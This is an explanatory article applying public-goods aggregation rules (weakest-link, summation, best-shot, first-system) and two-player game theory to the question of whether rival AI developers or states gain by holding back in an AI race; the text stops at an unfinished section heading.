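# How catastrophe risk combines across rival AI projects: weakest-link, summation and best-shot

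## AI safety as a shared good among rivals

Rival companies and states are building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some researchers think that a bad enough failure in any one of these efforts could harm people everywhere. If they are right, the risk to the world is some combination of the risks from each effort. An aggregation rule is the function that turns the safety or risk of each effort into the safety or risk of the world. Economists used such rules to describe sea walls and epidemics long before anyone applied them to AI. The rule determines what one developer achieves by being careful while others are not.

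People disagree about whether a company makes the world safer by holding back when it is sure its rival will race. Some think it does, because there is one fewer dangerous project. Others think the danger stays about the same and the company only gives up its lead, possibly to someone less careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of civilisational risk, notes that developers, firms or states may value safety and still believe that slowing down would put them at a strategic disadvantage. It also cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, the papers that discuss racing largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and differ mainly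 on whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. But an enforceable agreement matters much less if developers benefit from taking care without one.

Here, a project is a company's or state's effort to build frontier AI, treated as one decision-maker. This is a simplification, since real firms have factions and a state may contain several firms. A catastrophe is a disaster that harms all rivals, including those whose systems did not cause it, so a leak that ruins a single company does not count. Restraint means developing more slowly and carefully, or stopping. Slowing and stopping can have quite different effects, because a slower project may still finish, with a safer system, while one that stops leaves frontier development to its rivals.

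The company's decision involves weighing marginal risk against positional gain. Marginal risk is the extra probability of catastrophe from one more project racing, given what the others do. Positional gain is the expected benefit of improving one's chance of finishing ahead of a rival. The two views above are, in effect, different guesses about the marginal risk.

### What enemies can share

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep anybody else from using it. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, gives star-gazing as an example in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). When light pollution falls, everyone who looks up sees more, whether or not they helped to reduce it. This tempts people to free-ride, which means enjoying the good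 while leaving others to provide it. A national government can use taxes and laws to overcome this problem, but no world government can do the same to states, so a global public good depends on states choosing to supply it.

A good can have the two properties without any goodwill between those who share it. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary on climate negotiations, lists the eradication of smallpox and the prevention of nuclear war among the world's successes. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both benefited from the absence of a nuclear war, and neither could withhold that benefit from the other.

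If a company prevents an AI catastrophe by spending six months on extra testing, its fiercest competitor also survives and pays nothing. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues conclude in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety, because the benefits spread to everyone while the costs fall on the firm. They also point out that the tools for achieving safety need not be public goods. A firm can patent a technique or keep it secret, and some safety research (their example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model) may also help to build more powerful applications. Rivals who would all benefit from preventing a catastrophe may therefore still have good reasons not to share the techniques that prevent it.

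### Minimum, sum and maximum

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was simply the sum of what people contributed. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer set two other possibilities beside it. Write *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ for the contributions of *n* people and *X* for the amount that everyone gets:

- weakest-link rule: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
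- summation rule: *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ
- best-shot rule: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

He illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so the height of that dyke determines how well everyone is protected.

Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall short by much less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, an islander who skimps on his dyke drowns with the rest, so he cannot rely on other people's dykes. Only the largest contribution counts under the best-shot rule, so each person would like someone else to make it. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on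 each person doing his part. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the predictions in experiments with a sequential protocol and reported strong confirmation under all three rules, though their subjects were people in a laboratory rather than rival states.

Weakest-link goods can still be underprovided, even if the shortfall is smaller. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* considers Anarchia, a square island whose two owners, A and B, each hold half. B wants only a low dyke. A would pay for a higher one, but the water would still come over B's stretch, so A builds only as high as B does, and builds nothing if B builds nothing. The islanders reach the best outcome by themselves only if they want roughly the same level of protection.

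Brooks then objects to the example itself, because A could build a dyke around all of his own land. It would run along three side-lengths of the island rather than two, so it would cost more, but A would stay dry whatever B did. The weakest-link rule therefore holds only where nobody can protect himself alone. By definition, no project can escape a catastrophe that harms all rivals, though a state might hope to reduce the damage it suffers. Barrett expects something like this with bioterrorism, where countries will probably spend too little on preventing an attack anywhere and more on stockpiling vaccines at home.

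Barrett's work gives a real example of each rule. Smallpox eradication followed the weakest-link rule, since a single country where the virus still circulated could undo the work of all the others. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Barrett cites estimates that eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year for a one-time extra cost of about $100 million, yet the campaign came close to failing. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions follows the summation rule, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions regardless of where they come from.

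Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, illustrates the best-shot rule with a missile system that diverts an asteroid, where one country's success saves everybody. The commentary in Resources confidently predicts that a single country would find it worthwhile to act alone, while Anomaly expects some undersupply because leaders would rather have others pay. Barrett's condition for goods that are either supplied or not partly reconciles these views. The good will probably be supplied if the benefit to the country that gains most exceeds the whole cost, but if only the combined benefits of several countries exceed the cost, they have to coordinate.

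Blomquist and colleagues apply all three rules to AI, each to a different part of safety work. Common assessment standards need contributions from many parties. Basic monitoring has to reach every jurisdiction, because unsafe development in any one of them could endanger all of them. A breakthrough in an area such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) needs only one party to make it. AI safety as a whole may therefore have no single aggregation rule.

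### Safety upside down, and a fourth rule

Hirshleifer's rules describe amounts of something good, such as safety, while discussions of AI are usually about amounts of something bad, such as risk. Converting safety to risk swaps the minimum and the maximum. Suppose project A has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and project B a 10% chance, so their safety levels are 99% and 90%. Under the weakest-link rule, the world's safety is the lower of the two, 90%, so its risk is the higher of the two, 10%. Someone who applies "weakest-link means minimum" to the risks will wrongly get 1%, the figure for the safer project.

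Under the summation rule, each project adds its own risk to the total, which is roughly 11% here (small probabilities nearly add up, though the exact formula depends on how the failures are related). Under the best-shot rule, catastrophe requires both projects to fail, so the world's risk is at most the safer project's 1%. This rule applies only if the safer project's system or discoveries stop the harm that a reckless rival would otherwise cause. Being safe itself is not enough, just as a high dyke on one side of Anarchia does not stop water coming over a low one on the other side.

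Models of AI races add a fourth case, the first-system rule, under which the risk of catastrophe depends only on the safety of the project that reaches the decisive capability first. In the example, the risk is 1% if A wins and 10% if B wins. The order of finish therefore matters as well as the level of care, which distinguishes this rule from a minimum, a sum or a maximum. A project that slows down to be safer lowers its own risk, but it also lowers its chance of being the project that determines the outcome.

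### Four games that rivals might be playing

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a game between two AI projects, each can restrain itself or race, and each outcome gives each project a payoff, a number that is higher the more the project prefers that outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither project can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes it stable, but not necessarily good for anyone.

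We can set each project's payoff at 2 if both hold back and 0 if both race. The payoffs for racing alone and for holding back alone can then vary. *Cooperating to show that you care*, a study of costly helping as a signal, sorts four types of game the same way. In each table below, the first number in a cell is the payoff to the project that chooses the row, and the second is its rival's.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side races whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint:

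| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Racing earns 3 rather than 2 against a restrained rival, and 0 rather than −1 against a racing one, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race. Barrett describes pollution of the Great Lakes in the same way. The United States and Canada are both better off if both clean up, but each would most like the other to do it alone. Two countries can escape by treaty if each promises to clean up only as long as the other does, but Barrett argues that the threat to stop becomes less credible as the number of parties grows. The threat also requires a later round in which to carry it out. In the simulations of *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, where strategies met repeatedly and the successful ones spread, cooperation settled at about 80% even in the prisoner's dilemma, but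 a race that ends in catastrophe can't be repeated.

A stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each side restrains itself if the other does and races if the other races:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Race** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both rivals to restrain themselves, and also for both to race. Which one they reach depends on trust. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival restrains itself is above one half. The dykes of Anarchia have this form. In a textbook version that Brooks reproduces, each of two people gains 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise, and gives up 1 by contributing, so each wants to contribute only if the other will.

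An outside observer can easily confuse a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, because in both a project fears being the only one to hold back. Blomquist and colleagues call competition between states over AI a prisoner's dilemma because states fear their rivals will put resources into offensive capabilities instead of safety, but that fear fits a stag hunt equally well. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a state would do if it were confident that its rival was holding back.

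In chicken, each side races if the other holds back and holds back if the other races:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Joint racing is now the worst outcome for both sides. Without randomising, there are two stable outcomes, and in each, one side races and the other gives way. Each side therefore has a reason to look as if it will never give way. The game is also called the snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a drift that either could shovel. Each would rather sit in the car while the other digs, but digging alone is better than staying stuck.

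In a harmony game, restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Race** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Cheap precautions are often worth taking alone. Barrett notes that cutting the first unit of pollution usually costs a country almost nothing and brings it some benefit, so it has reason to act without waiting for others.

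The aggregation rule alone does not determine which of these games the rivals are in. In Barrett's analysis of disease eradication, eradication follows the weakest-link rule, but the game depends on each country's private costs and benefits. If a country finds it worthwhile to eliminate the disease at home once all others have done so, but not before, the countries need only coordinate, as in a stag hunt. If elimination is not worthwhile even then, though all would gain from eradication, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

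The tables also show that the claim that a rival will race anyway does not settle whether a project should race. If the claim is true, only the right-hand column matters. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a project that holds back against a racing rival gets −1 instead of 0, so it should race. In chicken and harmony it gets 1 instead of 0, so it should hold back. Justifying racing by the rival's behavior therefore also requires the premise that a second racer adds too little danger to outweigh the positional gain.

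## From the risk of each project to the risk to the world

The premise that a second racer adds little danger is a claim about marginal risk. People often argue about it with two slogans, that a single reckless project is enough to ruin everyone and that the risks of separate projects add up. Both can be true at once, although they sound like competing theories.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the phrase "global Russian roulette" for several powers that each accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI. Suppose each player independently has a one-in-six chance of firing a shot that kills everybody. The chance that everybody dies is then 16.7% with one player, 30.6% with two and 42.1% with three. Although one shot is enough to kill everybody, each additional player makes a shot more likely.

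Now suppose a mechanism links the three guns, so that either all of them fire or none does. One shot is still enough, but the second and third players add no risk, so the total stays at 16.7%. How much risk each extra player adds therefore depends on whether the failures tend to coincide, a factor missing from both slogans.

### When any single failure is enough

Say that a project fails if it causes a catastrophe. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability that project *i* fails and *R* for the risk to the world. If a single failure is enough, then

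max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ *R* ≤ min(1, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)

The risk to the world is at least the risk of the most dangerous project, and at most the sum of all the risks (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds. The idea goes back to George Boole's work on logic and probability in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived the bounds explicitly in 1935. He also proved that nobody can narrow them without information about how the events depend on one another.

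With two projects it is easy to see where the bounds come from. Adding the two risks counts the futures in which both projects fail twice, so we have to subtract those futures once:

*R* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − P(both fail)

The overlap can't be less than zero, so the combined risk is at most the sum of the two risks. The overlap also can't be more than the smaller risk, so the combined risk is at least the larger one.

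The risk to the world is at its lower bound when the failures overlap as much as possible, so that the most dangerous project fails whenever any other does. Hirshleifer's dykes work this way. The same storm hits them all, and a surge that tops a high dyke also tops the lowest. An AI equivalent might be a hidden flaw in a training method that every project uses. If the flaw is mild, only the most careless project fails, and if it is severe, they all do. The weakest-link rule is then exactly right, even though every project is dangerous.

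The risk to the world reaches its upper bound only if no two projects would ever fail in the same future. This is harder to imagine, but perhaps one project would fail only if AI improved in sudden jumps, and another only if it improved gradually. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues give engineering examples of both extremes in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis*. Parts from a single vendor with the same inspection history may tend to fail together. If one of two backup devices always switches on first, it may wear out while saving the other from wear.

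The sum is also exact if *p*ᵢ is instead the chance that project *i* causes the first catastrophe, since only one project can do so. But then stopping project *i* reduces the world's risk by less than *p*ᵢ, because in some cases another project would cause a catastrophe later.

Between the bounds lies the case of independent failures, where learning that one project has failed says nothing about the others. The world survives only if every project avoids catastrophe, and the chances of independent events multiply, so

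*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Engineers use this formula for a series system, which fails as soon as any part does. The independence assumption is explicit in the engineering handbook of NIST, the American standards institute. A textbook on the site Technocrazed retells a story from Bazovsky about a design team that had to discover for itself that such a system is less reliable than its weakest component. The team first assumed that the two were equally reliable, which was too optimistic because stronger components sometimes failed when the weakest one held. It then decided that the system was as reliable as its average component, which is even more optimistic.

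If failures tend to coincide, but not perfectly, the total risk lies between the highest project risk and the figure for independent failures. If they tend to exclude each other, it lies between the independence figure and the sum of the project risks. For a few small risks, the independence figure and the sum are nearly equal, so most of the disagreement is about how far shared failures reduce the total risk below both.

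With many projects, the risk to the world can depend heavily on how much their failures overlap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Suppose, for illustration, that each programme had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk to the world would be 1% if the failures overlapped completely, 51.5% if they were independent and 72% if no two ever coincided.

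### When only the winner counts, or when all must fail

Under the first-system rule a failure matters only if it happens to the winner. Write *w*ᵢ for the chance that project *i* finishes first, with these chances adding up to 1. Then

*R* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where *p*ᵢ now means the chance that project *i* causes a catastrophe if it wins. This is an average of the project risks, weighted by the chance of finishing first. The average that misled Bazovsky's engineers is correct here because only one project ever gets to do harm. The race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) has this structure: each competitor picks a level of safety, and the winner's level sets the risk of disaster.

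Under the best-shot rule all the projects must fail. If their failures are independent, then

*R* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Engineers call this a parallel system. The Boole–Fréchet argument also applies here and puts the risk between max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) and the smallest *p*ᵢ. The risk reaches the upper end when failures overlap completely, so that the safest project fails only when all the others do. A tendency to fail together therefore lowers the risk when any one failure is enough and raises it when all must fail. This means that companies' use of the same methods can make the world safer or less safe, depending on which case applies.

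The best-shot formula applies only when at least one project is running. If nobody builds the technology, it can't cause the catastrophe, but there is also no project to protect the world from some other danger.

Whether it is better to have many projects or few also depends on the rule. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that it is "very unclear" whether merging the Western projects would be good or bad, but leans against it because of the risk of concentrated power. The probability of catastrophe alone would not settle the question. Suppose two of five projects have solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), while the other three have not and will certainly fail. Suppose also that a single merged project would have a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The merged project leads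 to catastrophe with probability 60%. The five separate projects certainly lead to catastrophe if any failure is enough to cause it, and never do if one sound project can protect everyone. Under the first-system rule, the probability is again 60% if each project is equally likely to finish first.

### Three projects with invented risks

Suppose three projects have risks of 2%, 5% and 20%. These numbers are invented and aren't estimates for real companies. Restraint here means stopping altogether. The first-system row gives every remaining project an equal chance of finishing first, and the best-shot row treats failures as independent.

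| How the risks combine | All three continue | The 2% project stops | The 5% project stops | The 20% project stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Any failure is enough, independent | 25.5% | 24% | 21.6% | 6.9% |
| Sum of the risks | 27% | 25% | 22% | 7% |
| First-system | 9% | 12.5% | 11% | 3.5% |
| Best-shot | 0.02% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The first column shows that the same three projects can carry a one-in-four or a one-in-five-thousand chance of catastrophe. But for a project deciding whether to stop, the level of risk matters less than the difference between the columns, which is the project's marginal risk.

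Under the weakest-link rule, the world's risk stays at 20% if the 5% project stops, because the 20% project is still running. Only the most dangerous project has a positive marginal risk, equal to the difference between its risk and that of the next most dangerous project. Here that difference is 15 percentage points.

If the failures are independent and any one of them is enough, stopping the 5% project lowers the world's risk by 3.9 points. Its marginal risk is its own risk multiplied by the chance that no other project causes a catastrophe:

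0.05 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.0392

The reduction is less than the full 5 points because, in some cases where this project would have caused a catastrophe, another project would have caused one anyway. Adding the risks together assumes that no two projects would both fail, which makes the reduction the full 5 points.

Under the first-system rule the same decision makes the world *more* dangerous, by 2 points. The 5% project had a one-in-three chance of winning, and its exit passes that chance to two rivals whose average risk is 11%. If the chance passes to the others in proportion to their existing odds, the marginal risk is

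*w*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ − average risk of the others)

where the average again uses the others' chances of finishing first. This is negative for any project safer than its typical rival. It matters a good deal who inherits the lead. If the 2% project took over the 5% project's entire chance of winning, the world's risk would fall from 9% to 8%, but if the 20% project took it over, the risk would rise to 14%. "We would only hand the lead to someone worse" is thus a claim about one particular rival as well as about the rule.

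Under the best-shot rule, stopping the 5% project makes the risk twenty times larger, though still tiny. Even stopping the 20% project raises the risk, because that project would have saved the world in four out of five cases where both of the others failed. The rule counts every project that doesn't fail as a protector, and if that seems implausible for a reckless company, that is a reason to doubt the rule.

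The NIST handbook also covers intermediate cases, in which a system keeps working as long as some minimum number of its parts do. If two sound projects were needed to contain a failed one, catastrophe would require at least two of the three projects to fail, and the combined risk would be about 1.5%.

Restraint can also mean slowing down to be more careful. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Importance and Optimized Reliability Allocation (Analytical)*, a software vendor's manual, advises engineers to work first on the least reliable part of a series system, because it has the biggest effect on the whole. In the example with independent failures, cutting the 20% project's risk by one percentage point lowers the world's risk by 0.93 points, while the same cut at the 2% project lowers it by 0.76. The order reverses under the best-shot rule, where going from 2% to 1% at the safest project halves the world's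 risk and going from 20% to 19% at the most dangerous one lowers it by a twentieth.

Under the first-system rule, the effect of extra care on the world's risk depends on how much it slows the project. If the project with a 5% risk halved that risk and stayed just as fast, the world's risk would fall from 9% to about 8.2%. If the extra care also cut its chance of finishing first from one third to one fifth, with the other two projects sharing the difference equally, the world's risk would instead rise to 9.3%.

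### Does it matter less if the world is doomed anyway?

With independent failures, a project's marginal risk shrinks as its rivals become more dangerous. If a project with a 90% risk replaces the 20% one, the marginal risk of the 5% project drops from 3.9 percentage points to about half a point. The 5% project still removes one twentieth of the chance of survival that the others leave, and its marginal risk drops only because that chance is now smaller. A company could cite the smaller figure to argue that its own caution hardly matters, but that argument ignores the unchanged proportion.

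People seem to find this multiplication difficult. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks (roughly, risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% makes it only 3.2%. On average, participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that people were least likely to survive. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers the total risk under each complete plan instead of presenting the options one at a time. The table above does this for the decision to stop.

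The effect is small when all the risks are small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the difference is modest if people have a better than 90% chance of surviving each risk. Adding one percentage point to a 90% chance of surviving one risk raises the overall chance of survival by 10% more than adding it to a 99% chance of surviving another. Someone who thinks that every project is fairly safe can simply add the risks. Multiplying the survival chances matters for people who think that at least one rival is very dangerous, and they are often the ones who argue that restraint is futile.

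### What the formulas hold fixed

All of these calculations assume that the other projects don't change their behavior. When a competitor stops, a rival might feel less pressure to rush, or it might take more risks to exploit the opening. In the independent case, the benefit of stopping the 5% project would disappear if the 20% project's risk rose to 24% in response. Adding a project can also affect what others are able to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a coordinated pause becomes harder as more actors become capable of frontier development. A project that never fails could therefore still raise the world's risk in a way that the formulas don't include.

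Several projects may together cause a catastrophe that none of them would cause alone. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) considers the possibility that several models, each below a company's threshold for catastrophic risk, could exceed it together. If the danger comes from interactions between the models, the risk to the world can be higher than the sum of the project risks. This doesn't contradict the Boole–Fréchet bounds, which cover only catastrophes that at least one project causes on its own.

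Each *p*ᵢ itself combines several risks. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advanced AI brings several independent catastrophic risks, including misuse, and that some could materialise long after someone builds AGI. By their argument, solving alignment everywhere would eliminate only one of these risks. Each *p*ᵢ therefore means little unless we specify which harms it covers and over what period. Different harms may also combine across projects by different rules. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian notes that many real systems mix the weakest-link, summation and best-shot cases. For example, a project that is first to a decisive AI capability could still be vulnerable to a rival's engineered virus.

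Nobody can measure these probabilities well. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith broke his argument into premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He reworded the argument in several ways to check the result, but doubted that this did much to remove the effects of framing. His figure also covers the whole world and only one kind of danger, AI systems that seek power against human wishes, so it can't be used as an estimate of the risk from any one company.

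Working out whether stopping a project raises or lowers the risk to the world may take less information than working out by how much. If projects fail independently and any one failure is enough for a catastrophe, stopping a project that carries any risk lowers the risk to the world, provided the rivals don't react. Under the first-system rule, whether stopping a project raises or lowers the risk depends on whether it is safer than the rivals that would take its place, and a company that wants to keep racing has an obvious interest in believing that its own project is safer.

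## How the aggregation rule changes the game between two countries

A government deciding whether to race has to weigh its marginal risk against its positional gain. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) combine these in a model of two countries, with the United States and China in mind, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They wrote the paper for RAND, an American research organisation, so that policymakers could compare strategies without first taking a side on racing.

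### The RAND model

Each country chooses either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one, which is faster because it takes resources away from reducing risk. Restraint therefore means slowing down rather than stopping. The countries choose once and at the same time, and exactly one of them will end up developing AGI. Four numbers determine what they get:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
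- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the cost of the extra danger, which both countries bear if either of them accelerates.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives the expected payoff to the country that chooses the row, and its rival's payoffs mirror these.

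| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Race** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*. The expected benefit of doing so is the positional gain:

*R* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone then wins three times in four instead of half the time, and a win is worth 8 more than a loss, so *R* is 2.

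The game depends on whether *R* is larger than *c*. If *c* is 1, two restrained countries get 6 each. Either could get 7 by accelerating alone, which would leave the other with 3. If both accelerate, they get 5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone yields 5, which is less than the 6 each country gets from mutual restraint, so neither wants to accelerate first. But a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 1, and it would get 3 by accelerating too. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, as in a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. They conclude that the United States and China could cooperate if both came to think that the danger outweighs the first-mover advantage and each could check what the other was doing.

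In both versions, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, and the RAND researchers note that this is true of every game they analyse. This is because, in their models, once one country has accelerated, both incur the cost *c* whatever the other does, so the other can ignore the danger and think only about winning. Its own acceleration adds no risk, as the weakest-link rule implies when two countries are equally reckless. Chicken and harmony appear only in the RAND appendix, where they require odd conditions such as the slower country being more likely to win.

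The cost assumption is open to question. Only one country develops AGI in the model, yet both incur *c* even when the careful country gets there first. That may be right for some of the dangers the researchers list, such as instability between great powers, which an accelerated programme could cause without finishing. It seems wrong for loss of control, because in this case the accelerating country hasn't built an AGI. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one does, and leave that case to future work.

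### Letting the second racer add danger

The extension that follows is this reference's own derivation. It changes only the cost. Let *c*₁ be the cost to each country if one of them accelerates and *c*₂ the cost to each if both do. Only differences between payoffs matter, so we can subtract the payoff from mutual restraint from every cell:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −*R* − *c*₁ |
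| **Race** | *R* − *c*₁ | −*c*₂ |

Against a restrained rival, racing pays if *R* exceeds *c*₁. Against a racing rival, it pays if −*c*₂ is greater than −*R* − *c*₁, which means that *R* exceeds *c*₂ − *c*₁. This difference is the second racer's marginal risk, expressed as a cost. A country can therefore have a reason to start a race but not to join one, or to join one but not to start it:

| | Joining pays (*R* > *c*₂ − *c*₁) | Joining does not pay (*R* < *c*₂ − *c*₁) |
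|---|---|---|
| **Starting pays (*R* > *c*₁)** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Starting does not pay (*R* < *c*₁)** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

In all four games both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, because when both race, their positional gains cancel out and only the expected harm remains. This would not always be true if fast development had benefits besides positional gain. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a game in which two parties each decide whether to let an AI system design its own successors. A party that does so gains 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to each party. If the damages add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is 3/4 and a harmony game when *r* is 3/2. When *r* is 1/4, both are better off if both go ahead, which the RAND payoffs rule out.

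Conitzer then assumes that the second party adds no damage, and the harmony game at *r* = 3/2 becomes a stag hunt. He compares this to two neighbours in a duplex who both like candles and suspect that the builders used extremely flammable materials. If they did, one candle will burn down the whole house, so a tenant whose neighbour has already lit one might as well enjoy his own. Both tenants lighting candles is therefore an equilibrium. Conitzer thinks it would be absurd to end up there, but suggests that people might drift into it out of habit if candles used to be small and harmless.

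### The same danger under four rules

The aggregation rule determines how *c*₂, the expected harm if both countries race, relates to *c*₁, the expected harm if only one does. Under the weakest-link rule, a second, equally reckless country adds no harm, so *c*₁ and *c*₂ both equal *c*. Under the summation rule, *c*₁ is *c* and *c*₂ is 2*c*. Under the first-system rule, an accelerated project does harm only if it wins. A lone racer wins with probability 1 − *x*, so *c*₁ is (1 − *x*)*c*. If both race, an accelerated project is sure to win, so *c*₂ is *c*. Under the best-shot rule, a single restrained project protects everyone, so *c*₁ is zero and *c*₂ is *c*.

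With *R* still at 2 and *x* at 0.25, the games are:

| Rule | *c*₁ | *c*₂ − *c*₁ | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | *c* | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Summation | *c* | *c* | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony | Harmony |
| First-system | 0.75*c* | 0.25*c* | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
| Best-shot | 0 | *c* | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Chicken |

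When *c* is 1, every rule gives a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the danger is small compared with the prize doesn't need to settle which rule applies, because the rule won't change what the countries do.

As the danger grows, a country's best choice starts to depend on the rule. When *c* is 10, a country that is certain its rival will race should join the race under the weakest-link rule and hold back under the other three.

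Under the summation rule, a country's best choice doesn't depend on what its rival does, so the game is neither a stag hunt nor chicken. Racing adds *c* to the country's own losses in either case, so it should race if *R* is larger than *c* and hold back if *R* is smaller. It is indifferent if the two are equal.

Under the first-system rule, joining a race is less harmful than starting one. A racing rival would already win three times in four against a careful country, so a second racer replaces a careful winner only in the remaining quarter of cases. This produces a stag hunt when *c* lies between about 2.7 and 8, and harmony above that. The harmony arises only if a careful country slows down but keeps some chance of winning. If restraint meant stopping, a lone racer would be sure to win, *x* would be zero and *c*₁ would equal *c*₂, as under the weakest-link rule.

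The best-shot rule creates a game of Chicken because a country can race safely as long as the other holds back. Each would like to race and leave the other to protect the world.

The weakest-link and summation rules are the two ends of a range, and Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between them. Let *k* be the chance that the second country's project would also fail, given that the first country's does. If the two projects are equally risky, *c*₂ is (2 − *k*)*c*, and the second racer adds (1 − *k*)*c*. When *c* is 3, the game is a harmony game if *k* is below one third and a stag hunt if it is above. When *c* is 10, it stays a harmony game until *k* reaches 80%. So if the danger is great enough, each country does best to hold back whatever the other does, even if the two projects share most of their failures.

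### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose that a country in a stag hunt expects its rival to hold back with probability *q*. Under the weakest-link rule, the expected payoffs are

restraint: −(1 − *q*)(*R* + *c*)

racing: *qR* − *c*

and restraint is better if *q* exceeds *R*/*c*. Holding back always costs the country *R* in lost position, but it prevents the danger only if the rival holds back as well. When *c* is 3, a country needs to be at least 67% confident in its rival, and when *c* is 10, 20% is enough. Greater danger makes cooperation easier because it lowers the trust required. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) treats trust as the main problem in weakest-link games generally.

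For any of the rules, restraint pays if

*qc*₁ + (1 − *q*)(*c*₂ − *c*₁) > *R*

The left side is the harm that the country expects its own racing to add. Under the first-system rule with *c* at 3, the required trust is 83%, which is higher than under the weakest-link rule because a lone racer might lose and do no harm. Under the summation rule, *q* drops out, so trust doesn't matter. Under the best-shot rule, the effect of trust reverses, and a country should hold back only if its rival is *unlikely* to. When *c* is 10, it should race if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will hold back.

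The aggregation rule affects the case for verification, which Abraham and colleagues consider essential to cooperation. Under the weakest-link rule, a country has a reason to keep to the slow pace if inspectors find that its rival is doing so. Under the best-shot rule, the country can conclude from the same finding that it can safely race.

### Is the race a trust dilemma?

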